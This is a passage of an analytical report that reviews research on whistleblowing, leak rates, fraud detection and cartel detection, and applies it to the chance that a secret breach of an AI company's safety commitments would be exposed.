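Employees may also wait for others to speak up because they doubt that anyone would believe a lone accuser. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is heavy compared with the gain from abuse, each victim is more willing to report if others are likely to. The abuser therefore has reason not to abuse too many people, and a victim can infer that the others probably have nothing to report. Reports then carry hardly any information, and abuse is common. One remedy is a lighter punishment, the opposite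 of what the basic deterrence model suggests. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result for witnesses who risk retaliation, when a court pools their accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence.

This argument applies better to separate breaches in separate teams than to a single breach that fifty colleagues saw, because those colleagues can confirm one another's accounts.

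Companies also have some control over who knows about wrongdoing. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, point out that rewards for reporting give employers a reason to choose staff who are unlikely to report over staff who are more productive. Even without rewards, the organisers of a hidden project have reason to pick loyal staff, so *r* is probably lowest in such projects.

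### How long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used real secrets to estimate how often people leak. The aim was to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. In the model, each person who knows has a small probability *x* per year of letting the secret out, on purpose or by accident. With *N* people, the hazard rate is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*N* a year, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is

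1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *x*)^*N*))

Grimes estimated *x* from three scandals that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
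| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The rates for the NSA and Tuskegee are low partly because Grimes used very large headcounts. For the NSA, Grimes counted the entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing of the programme. Grimes did this to make secrets look as durable as possible. Even at the lowest rate, a secret shared by more than about 2,500 people has more than a 5 percent chance of being exposed within five years.

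A secret is much less likely to come out when fewer people share it. Between the lowest and highest rates, the chance that it comes out within a year ranges from 0.02 to 1.2 percent if fifty people share it, and from 0.4 to 20 percent if a thousand do. Even the highest rate is about eighty times lower than the 2 percent per person in the earlier examples.

The original paper contained a mathematical error, which readers discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). When the group shrank over time, the formula implied that the chance of a secret having come out could fall, which is impossible. Grimes replaced the formula in *Correction* (2016). The error does not affect the figures given here, which assume a group of constant size. The corrected version still treats a yearly probability as a rate, so the hazard can never exceed 1 a year, and even a secret known to everyone on Earth would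 have a 37 percent chance of staying secret for a year. This flaw makes little difference for groups of a few hundred.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, because all three secrets came out. Grimes accepts that this may make the estimates too high, but thinks the generous headcounts more than compensate. Nobody can check this, since we don't know how many people are keeping the secrets that remain hidden. The highest estimate is also 60 times the lowest, which makes it hard to predict anything about a particular company.

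A leak may also take years to have any effect. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic tests before the scandal became public. In the model of the employee's decision, his *s* was close to zero for years.

### Experiments on protection and rewards

Experimenters can change the reward or the protection while keeping everything else the same. But laboratory participants usually risk a small payment rather than a career, so the results are a better guide to whether a policy raises or lowers reporting than to how many employees would report.

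Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower protection*, tested legal protection and found, as they expected, that it led to more reports of misbehaviour. But it also attracted claims without merit, which gave the prosecutors in the experiment less reason to investigate. Mechtenberg and colleagues conclude that this held back deterrence. Protection lowers *K*, but it also lowers *s* if it attracts many claims without merit.

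*Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the study, compared easily obtained protection, based on what the employee believed, with stricter protection based on facts. The easily obtained protection increased both truthful and fraudulent reports, while the stricter protection reduced the damage from fraudulent ones. In AI companies, strict rules could leave some employees unprotected, because they may see only part of a breach and have no way to prove the rest.

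Laboratory experiments such as *Motivating Whistleblowers*, by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, have generally found that money makes people more willing to report. The clearest exception is *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, in which Fiorin (2023) asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Fiorin randomly varied whether employees received money for reporting an absence and whether they expected the report to have consequences.

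| | Reported a colleague, without payment | Reported a colleague, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Employees saw examples of possible penalties | 15% | 10% |
| Fiorin guaranteed not to forward reports to the government | 6% | 12% |

Payment doubled reporting when a report could not hurt anyone and cut it by a third when a report could. Fiorin attributes the drop to people's objection to taking money for harming others. A reward might therefore deter an AI researcher whose report would get a friend fired. It might discourage reporting less if the blame would fall on a distant executive, or if the breach, unlike missing a day's work, endangered the public.

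Employees also need to see that reports have consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which misconduct spread quickly among participants who had no whistleblowing system or did not use the one they had. When punishment was severe and certain, participants did report, and misconduct fell substantially. According to the paper, a company that promises zero tolerance but does not enforce it might make matters worse. The internal teams that the White House Accord requires could have this problem, because the Accord attaches no legal penalty to anything they find.

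### Hiding who reported

An employee who reports confidentially can still be identified. If only four people knew that a company skipped a safety test, and an auditor arrives a week later, the company will suspect those four.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, analyses a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against a potential informant if the authorities intervene. If the authorities act on every report and never act without one, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that the informant reported. The wrongdoer can then retaliate only when the informant has reported, so the informant keeps quiet. The authorities therefore learn more if they make their response to each report partly random.

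Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the one employee who knows about its breach has reported it. If investigators act only on reports, their arrival raises the company's estimate to 100 percent. If they investigate 60 percent of reported companies and 30 percent of the rest, their arrival raises it only to 33 percent. This helps protect the employee, but investigators ignore four reports in ten and spend time on companies that nobody has reported.

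*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, July 2026) proposes a formal guarantee of this kind. An auditor is responsible for several targets, which can be companies or teams within one company. In each round, the auditor counts the reports about each target since that target's last audit, adds random noise to every count, and audits the target with the highest noisy total. The company can see whom the auditor picks and knows how the method works, but it can't tell whether a report or the noise caused an audit.

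The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing information without revealing any one person's contribution. Adding or removing one report can change the probability of any audit outcome by at most *δ*. Richter and Kusner prove that this limits the increase in the company's chance of correctly guessing whether somebody filed that report to *δ*/2, whatever the company believed beforehand. If *δ* is 0.1, a company that starts with even odds can be right at most 55 percent of the time after watching every audit. The protection is weaker for an employee who reports repeatedly, because *k* reports from one person raise the limit from *δ* to *kδ*.

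In a simpler method called randomised response, the auditor chooses a target at random with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses the one with the most reports. To give the same guarantee, the auditor has to choose at random nearly all the time. With 50 targets, an auditor who ignores reports misses the most-reported target 98 percent of the time. Randomised response with *δ* at 0.1 still misses it at least 88 percent of the time, however many reports there are. Noisy counts do better because a large enough number of reports outweighs the noise. In Richter and Kusner's simulation of 50 targets over 1,000 rounds, noisy counts performed nearly as well as counts without noise.

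The loss of accuracy is still large when there are few reports. If an auditor must choose between two companies that have both gone 100 rounds without an audit, Richter and Kusner's noise formula implies the following chances of picking the one with fewer reports.

| Difference in number of reports | *δ* = 0.05 | *δ* = 0.10 | *δ* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| 10 | 36% | 24% | 8% |
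| 30 | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A breach at an AI company might produce only one report. If one report can change the probability of any outcome by at most 10 percentage points, a lone whistleblower can't raise the chance of an audit by more than 10 points, and better engineering can't change that. The method makes reporting less risky, but it also limits what a single report can achieve. It therefore suits employees who would feel obliged to report whatever the result (those with a high *D*), and breaches that dozens of people are willing to report.

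Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits and assume that the auditor never leaks the reports. Their guarantee also covers only what a company can infer from the choice of target. An auditor who asks about a particular skipped test reveals much more. The company's own access logs might too, if they show who opened the test records the week before.

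## Who exposed the corporate wrongdoing that came to light

Experiments can show what makes people more willing to report wrongdoing, but not how often employees are the first to expose it in real cases. The best evidence on that comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. It found that detection depended on a wide mix of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on the standard watchdogs (investors, auditors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC). Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group outside management, but still only 26 of the 216.

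### How the economists traced 216 alleged frauds

Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 class action lawsuits that shareholders brought against companies over alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price, so the sample would miss few frauds that mattered to investors. The bigger risk is that it includes companies that did nothing wrong, so the researchers applied six filters to remove weak suits. Their September 2009 draft describes the procedure in detail.

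They kept only alleged frauds that ended after a 1995 law had made frivolous suits harder to bring, and only US companies with at least $750 million in assets. That left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits in which the alleged wrongdoers were outside agents, such as the banks that sell new shares, rather than the company's own managers. From the 230 cases left, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would turn out wrong. The final 216 include Enron and WorldCom. Most settled without any admission of guilt, so strictly speaking they are still allegations.

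For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to find who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. They gave no credit to people who supplied damning documents after that chain had begun. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the company's whistleblower. They credited a journalist only if the article pointed to no other source. A research assistant and at least one of the economists coded each case separately, and the economists coded every case again a year later. Share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the date they picked, which suggests they usually found the right moment.

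Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, can profit from spreading bad news without putting their names to it. The economists therefore credited them with any case in which short selling had been unusually heavy in the three months before the exposure. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22 and left the employees' total at 26.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The economists call the other 152 cases external, although employees exposed some of them.

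| Who exposed the fraud first | Cases | Share of the 152 | Median length of the fraud, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 1.40 |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 1.22 |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 0.76 |
| Journalists | 20 | 13.2% | 1.30 |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 1.19 |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 1.17 |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 1.89 |
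| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.12 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 1.18 |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.36 |
| All external detectors | 152 | 100% | 1.20 |

The well-known 17 percent is therefore employees' share of the external cases only. Their share of all 216 cases is 12 percent, which better measures how often an exposed fraud first came out through an employee. That figure may be slightly too low, because some of the 64 internal cases could have started with an employee's complaint to a manager. The economists tried to allow for this by crediting the whistleblower whenever a company seemed to have confessed because somebody was about to expose it.

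The 17 percent figure hardly changes with the method. It is 19 percent in the 112 cases with the clearest evidence of who exposed the wrongdoing first, and 17 percent if larger settlements count for more. Dyck and colleagues put it at 19 percent in a 2007 draft.

Journalists are the exception, as their share rises from 13 to 24 percent when larger settlements count for more. This is because a reporter gains little from exposing a small fraud at an obscure company. The median company exposed by journalists had assets of $11.4 billion, compared with $3.5 billion for those exposed by employees. Leading AI developers are large and famous, so reporters have more reason to investigate them than to investigate a typical company in this sample.

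### What happened to the employees who spoke up

Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, could happen without several employees knowing, and that most of those employees are not accomplices. If that is right, employees knew about nearly all 216 frauds but were the first to expose only an eighth of them. In most of the other cases, employees would have known but kept quiet, or spoken too late or to the wrong person.

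More than half of the named whistleblowers were executives or senior finance staff, including a chief executive, a chief financial officer and a corporate controller. People in these jobs can see a company's accounts. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be the people who see test results and records of computing use, and they may be much more junior. The case in the sample most like a broken safety commitment is probably Northeast Utilities, where an engineer, George Galatis, encountered misconduct by management while trying to uphold operating safety standards. Co-workers shunned him, he left the company, and he later said he would not blow the whistle again.

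Other whistleblowers reported worse consequences. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not find another job, left his home town and said he had faced threats and a break-in. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. Weston Smith, a vice president who exposed the fraud at HealthSouth, had taken part in it and received a 27-month prison sentence.

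In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The percentage covers only about 17 cases and excludes employees who stayed anonymous. The 2009 draft is inconsistent about the share who did so, giving 45 percent in its introduction and 37 percent in its analysis. Its case list includes ten unnamed whistleblowers, which fits the lower figure. If none of those ten suffered reprisals, the rate for all employee whistleblowers would be about 52 percent.

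In 29 percent of the named cases, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal. The economists could not tell whether companies had fired these employees for raising the matter internally, or whether the employees went public as revenge for being fired. Someone who has already been fired risks much less by reporting fraud, so some whistleblowing may result from dismissals that had nothing to do with the fraud.

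Another motive, fear of prosecution, seemed relevant in 35 percent of the named cases, mostly those of finance staff who might have shared the blame. Breaking a voluntary AI commitment is not a crime, so an AI engineer who helps skip a promised test does not have this reason to confess.

Three of the unnamed cases involved groups: unionised maintenance workers at the airline America West, a union at the railway Union Pacific, and doctors employed by PhyCor. All three groups apparently hoped to improve their working conditions. Acting together makes it harder for a company to single anyone out, and it avoids the problem of each person waiting for someone else to go first.

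Exposing fraud also hurt outside auditors. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else outside the company. They didn't win noticeably more new clients to make up for it. The auditors that AI companies must hire under the White House Accord will have the same problem if the company they audit can replace them.

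### Rewards and legal protection

Most of these employees had no prospect of a reward. The main exception was health care, where the US government pays many of the bills, so an employee can bring a qui tam suit and collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 external cases in health care (41 percent) and 19 of the 135 elsewhere (14 percent). The difference is statistically significant, but with only 17 health care cases, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 percent.

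Dyck and colleagues checked two other possible explanations for the gap between health care and other industries. People in heavily regulated industries may be more sensitive to misconduct, and health care companies may have fewer layers of management between ordinary staff and executives. Employees were less likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud in industries with taller hierarchies, but neither factor accounted for the gap. Health care also did not attract a larger share of weak lawsuits, since 13 of its 30 suits failed the filters, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere.

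The rewards can be very large. The 2009 draft lists three, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though the first two appear beside the same executive, Donald McLendon. They took five to ten years to arrive. In their summary of the research, Dyck and colleagues recommend extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general. Qui tam suits would be hard to apply to AI commitments because they require money that the government can recover. A suit might be possible against a developer that sold the government a model with false assurances about its testing, but not against one that broke a promise to its rivals.

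Legal protection without a financial reward had no visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal. It also required boards to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Employees exposed 18 percent of the external cases in which the alleged fraud ended before the Act, and 13 percent of those in which it ended afterwards. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little consolation to an employee whose colleagues no longer speak to them, and that job protection is no help if the fraud bankrupts the company.

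This is weak evidence that protection fails. Only 38 of the external cases came after the Act, and employees exposed five of them, compared with the seven they would have exposed at the earlier rate. Over the same period the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent, as new rules made them more responsible for finding fraud, and that alone would shrink everyone else's share. If the auditors' cases are left out, the employees' share fell only from 20 to 17 percent. If larger settlements count for more, it rose from 15 to 24 percent. Studies of how companies behave when reporting becomes easier are a better test of protection, because a share of detections is not a probability.

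### How long the frauds lasted

The median fraud that an employee exposed had run for about 17 months, compared with about 14 months for all external detectors. Analysts were the quickest, at nine months.

Each length is the lawsuit's class period, the time over which the suit alleges misconduct, as the court finally certified it. A class period can start later than the wrongdoing, because shareholders sue over misleading statements and the wrongdoing may have begun some time before the company made one. The economists also capped the lengths at three years, which doesn't affect the median of 1.40 years but hides how long the slowest cases took.

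The differences in median fraud length in the table don't show that employees are slow to expose fraud. If all frauds were alike and each kind of detector found them at its own steady rate, the median length would be the same for every detector, because a slow detector gets credit only for the frauds it happens to find early. The differences must therefore come from something else. Analysts may catch more of the frauds that soon show up in published figures, leaving employees to expose the others. Employees may also become more willing to report as a fraud drags on. Or the gap of about ten weeks could be chance, since it is based on 26 cases.

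The median length of exposed frauds is also a poor guide to the chance of detection. Suppose every unexposed fraud stops after three years and cannot be discovered later. If each ongoing fraud has a 2 percent chance of being exposed each month, 52 percent come to light, and their median length is 15 months. If the monthly chance is 0.5 percent, only 17 percent come to light, but their median length is 17 months. An observer who saw only the exposed cases could hardly distinguish the two situations, although a company considering fraud would be three times as likely to be caught in the first.

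The lengths of the frauds still help us judge whether exposure would come in time. More than half of the frauds that employees exposed had lasted over a year. In the example of two countries that pause AI development, a country that cheated needed 12 months to gain a decisive lead, so most exposures on this timetable would have come too late to stop it.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde, 2018) examined US enforcement actions against companies that had misrepresented their finances. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and employees paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may be more common in cases with strong evidence, which would move faster anyway. But if whistleblowers cause some of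 the difference, an employee's report raises the expected penalty by making exposure more likely and the penalty larger.

### Why theft from an employer is a poor guide

Employees have a better record in a much larger collection of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members every two years about cases they have handled. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips.

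Multiplying the two figures suggests that employees' tips uncovered about 24 percent of the cases, twice the 12 percent in the American corporate frauds. Another 14 percent of tips were anonymous. If all of those came from employees, employees' tips would account for about 30 percent of the cases.

But ACFE studies a different kind of wrongdoing, occupational fraud, which it defines as deliberately misusing an employer's resources to enrich oneself. Ninety percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, such as padded expenses and fake invoices. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, so an employee who reports a thieving colleague risks little, and somebody is likely to act on the report. Organisations dismissed 68 percent of the culprits. When the company itself is the wrongdoer, the person who receives the report may have ordered the wrongdoing.

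Employers also look for theft themselves. Internal audit found 15 percent of the cases and management reviews found 13 percent. Auditors and managers have far less freedom to look for a breach that the chief executive has approved. About a third of the whistleblowers who told somebody directly, instead of using a hotline or other formal channel, went to their own supervisor. Telling a supervisor is a sensible way to report a colleague who steals, but it would often be useless against a decision made by top executives.

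In one respect, though, a broken safety commitment is harder to hide than theft by an employee. A clerk can steal for years without telling anybody, but a company needs the cooperation of several people to skip its safety tests or hide a training run, and any of them might talk.

The detection lags reflect who the culprit was:

| Type of case | Median time before detection |
|---|---|
| All cases | 12 months |
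| Culprit was an ordinary employee | 8 months |
| Culprit was a manager | 14 months |
| Culprit was an owner or executive | 23 months |
| Financial statement fraud | 24 months |

The last two rows are the closest to wrongdoing by a company, and both are about twice the overall median. Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately falsifies the organisation's accounts, made up only 6 percent of the cases. About two years is a better starting point than 12 months for using ACFE's numbers to predict how quickly employees would expose a breach at an AI company.

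Cases exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as the median for all cases, while those caught by surveillance and monitoring had lasted six. Organisations with a formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channel may explain some of that difference, but organisations that set one up probably have better controls of other kinds too.

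ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent all occupational fraud. Its members report cases that somebody thought worth investigating, so the data omit fraud that nobody noticed and small thefts that managers dealt with quietly.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker assembled a much smaller random sample of notable whistleblowers, but they traced each person through the whole process. The sample has 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, of which intelligence is the most common. Slightly more than half of the cases involve companies, and 43 percent involve governments. A fifth concern safety violations. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed.

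At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to outsiders, but at least 83 percent of the final reports went to outsiders. Many whistleblowers evidently reported internally first, got no result and then turned to an outsider.

The wrongdoing lasted much longer. In the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end, the median length was three years. A quarter of them lasted eight years or more, and two lasted 26 and 38 years. The two sets of figures cover different cases, so we can't simply subtract one from the other, but they suggest that the eventual whistleblower's hesitation accounts for less than half of a typical delay. The rest would be the time before that person found out, plus the time between the first report and somebody stopping the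 wrongdoing. If so, helping employees decide faster whether to report would shorten the delay less than getting their reports to somebody willing to act.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only clear cases, and the higher one adds those where the facts were unclear. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 percent, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20 to 30 percent. At least four whistleblowers received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least 17 percent.

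These rates are lower than the 82 percent among the named employees in the corporate frauds, but they are hard to compare because the fraud sample consists entirely of large companies, while the other is nearly half government. The definitions of retaliation also differ, since one includes harassment and the other only changes to a person's job. Both samples probably overstate the risk of retaliation for an average employee who reports something, because a person whose employer fixes the problem and thanks them has no reason to go to court or talk to a newspaper. But potential whistleblowers see the same famous cases and may judge the danger by them.

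Beri and Baker point out that their sample favours well-known cases, and this distorts the other figures too. A scandal that lasted ten years attracts more attention than one that an employee stopped after a month, so the median of three years is probably too long for whistleblowing in general. In at least two thirds of the cases, an earlier whistleblower had already reported the organisation. This is not surprising, since most of the organisations were very large, but it shows that one exposure often fails to prevent further wrongdoing.

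### Missing cases and secret tips

These samples leave out frauds that nobody caught and, as Dyck and colleagues say of their own sample, frauds caught so early that the public never heard of them.

Records of exposed wrongdoing probably make employees look less useful than they are, because they leave out problems caught early. If an engineer tells a manager that a promised test is missing and the company then runs it, the engineer has done what a safety pact depends on, but no such record will include it. Undetected frauds have the opposite effect. The more of them there are, the further the insider detection probability falls below the employees' 12 percent share. Other researchers have tried to estimate how many frauds go undetected.

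Employees may also deserve credit for some cases attributed to others. A newspaper protecting its source may print a story without mentioning that it had one, and under the economists' rule the journalist then gets the credit. The economists admit that they cannot rule out secret tips from employees, which would make their count for employees too low. Of the 11 cases that daily newspapers exposed, 10 appeared in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. One explanation they offer is that insiders take their secrets only to the most prestigious papers.

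The size of this error has a limit. If an employee had secretly prompted all 20 of the journalists' cases, employees would account for 46 of the 152 external cases, or 30 percent. Regulators also receive confidential tips, and if employees had prompted all 30 cases credited to the SEC and other government agencies as well, their share would be half. The true share is presumably well below that, since reporters and regulators find some frauds by themselves. Crediting employees with more of these cases would raise their share of detections, but not the overall likelihood that a fraud is detected.

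## Estimates of the wrongdoing that is never exposed

To estimate how likely a fraud is to be exposed, researchers need to know roughly how many frauds stay hidden. They can't count those directly, but they can sometimes infer the number. One way is to find a time when people investigated a group of companies so thoroughly that little stayed hidden, and compare how much fraud was exposed then with how much normally is. Researchers who study cartels more often base their estimates on how long exposed cartels had lasted, or on how often the authorities catch the same firm twice.

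### The search of Arthur Andersen's clients

The best estimate for corporate fraud comes from *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), by the economists who traced the 216 alleged frauds. The paper uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed US companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion too. They had to find new auditors, who did not want to be blamed for earlier frauds, and journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for similar scandals. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so the prospect of it could not have deterred frauds that were already under way.

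The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had used other auditors, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light in the 25 months from then to the end of 2003.

In either group, the share of companies exposed equals the share committing fraud, *f*, multiplied by the chance that a fraud comes to light, *p*. Dividing the share for the other companies (O) by the share for Andersen's former clients (A) gives

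(*f*O × *p*O) / (*f*A × *p*A)

If the two groups were equally fraudulent, *f*O and *f*A cancel. If the search exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, *p*A is 1. Under both assumptions, the ratio equals *p*O, the detection probability in normal conditions.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four measures of misconduct. The counts in the table follow from the totals and ratios they report.

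| Measure | Former Andersen clients exposed | Other companies exposed | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder class actions for fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

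Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the first two measures, because new auditors are good at finding faulty accounts and so probably found most of them. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

Of the 189 cases behind the figure of one third, 168 are corrected accounts, a measure that Dyck and colleagues say does not capture fraud. The class actions are closer to the 216 alleged frauds and give a figure of 0.47. Dyck and colleagues think this is too high, because the search concentrated on accounts and many frauds are not found there. In 35 percent of the suits in their earlier sample, the company had hidden some other violation from its investors. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for not disclosing that much of its revenue came from price-fixing. A new auditor would be unlikely to discover price-fixing, or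 that an AI company had skipped a promised safety test. The method is therefore least informative about the misconduct most like a broken safety commitment.

### Were Andersen's clients simply worse?

The same ratio would appear if Andersen's clients had been three times as fraudulent as other companies and the extra scrutiny had uncovered no additional fraud. Given Andersen's reputation, it is natural to suspect that its clients were more fraudulent.

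Dyck and colleagues tested it by comparing the two groups on eight measures in 1998–2000, before the scandal. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. Among Andersen's clients, 7.0 percent faced class actions, compared with 8.5 percent of the others. Corrected accounts were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients (16.4 against 13.7 percent), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the eight measures use warning signs calculated from the accounts, so they don't depend on anyone having caught the company.

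Earlier research had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which handled Enron. When the economists compared Andersen's Texas clients with similar Texas companies, they found no difference, and leaving Texas out of the main comparison hardly changed the results. Leaving out communications and transport companies, however, raised the estimate for fraud that auditors exposed from 0.29 to 0.59. Only seven such cases were among Andersen's former clients, so a few companies can change the estimate that much. The estimate from corrected accounts stayed between 0.31 and 0.37 whichever industry the economists left out.

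They also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. This makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were in businesses more prone to fraud. It also suggests that the search exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, not just frauds that would have come out later anyway.

### Why one third is probably too high

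The search probably missed some frauds. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved with them to a new firm and had less reason to look for old mistakes. If the search exposed only 70 percent of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection probability falls from 0.33 to 0.23 (0.33 × 0.7). Scrutiny of every other company also rose after Enron and WorldCom, so the "normal" rate is higher than it would be in an ordinary year. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound.

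They treat 0.33 as the share of frauds that ever come to light. Strictly, it is the chance that a fraud still hidden at the end of November 2001 came out during the next 25 months. The two are probably close, since the exposed frauds had lasted only 590 days on average, according to an earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014). But the figure excludes frauds that came out before those 25 months began, so a company just starting a fraud might face a somewhat higher chance of eventual exposure. Spread evenly over the 25 months, a 0.33 chance is 1.6 percent a month, or about 17 percent a year.

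Other estimates of the detection probability are mostly lower. The 2014 draft put it at 0.27, using a narrower comparison of what auditors found. A second method in the draft gave a similar result without relying on Andersen. It compared two groups of companies. In one, analysts and other potential detectors had unusually strong incentives and opportunities to find fraud, and in the other these were normal. Dyck and colleagues also cite a statistical model by Zakolyukina that puts the probability at only 0.06. That model covers any manipulation of accounts and implies that 73 percent of chief executives do it, so many of the undetected cases are presumably minor.

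The most recent figure is an informed guess from ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), which drew on 396 responses from fraud specialists and others. Respondents reported that companies lost an average of 1.06 percent of revenue to known fraud in 2024 and guessed that the true loss was 2.5 percent, so known fraud would account for 42 percent of the money lost. That is close to the Andersen estimate, but it measures money rather than cases, and much of what it counts would be theft from the company rather than fraud by it.

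### What the length of a cartel reveals

Like a secret breach of a safety pact, a cartel continues only if several people at each company cooperate. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) presented a way to estimate how often authorities catch cartels, using only the start and end dates of those they caught. Economists have been estimating this rate ever since.

The method assumes that every cartel faces the same constant chance of discovery, regardless of its age. The average cartel then lasts for one divided by the yearly hazard rate, so a researcher can calculate the hazard rate from the average length. If exposed cartels lasted 3.5 years on average, the hazard rate is 1/3.5, or 0.29 a year, which means a 25 percent chance of discovery in any one year.

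*Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied the method to cartels that the European Commission had convicted, and *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (2019) applied it to Spanish cases. The newest estimate, in *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), is for Peru.

| Study | Cartels | Estimated chance of detection per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 US convictions, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
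| Combe and colleagues | 86 European convictions, 1969–2007 | 12.9–13.3% |
| *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* | Spanish cases, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| Galano and García Oré | 44 Peruvian cases, 1992–2024 | 25% (18–31%) |

These are yearly chances, but readers often mistake them for the share of cartels that authorities ever catch. A cartel that faces a 15 percent chance each year has a 62 percent chance of being caught within six years. Galano and García Oré come close to the same mistake. They compare their 25 percent a year with the 54 percent that Peru's competition authority had assumed, on average, when setting fines, and suggest that the fines may have been too low. But a 25 percent yearly chance compounds to about 63 percent over 3.5 years, the average length of a cartel in their data, so the comparison doesn't show that the authority overestimated the chance of catching cartels.

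*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) describes a deeper problem, which is that dates alone cannot separate a cartel's chance of being discovered from its chance of collapsing by itself. Cartels collapse when members cheat or the market changes. Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17 percent chance each year of either collapsing or being discovered. The same data could fit a 15 percent yearly chance of discovery, in which case authorities eventually catch 88 percent of cartels, or a 2 percent chance, in which case they catch 12 percent.

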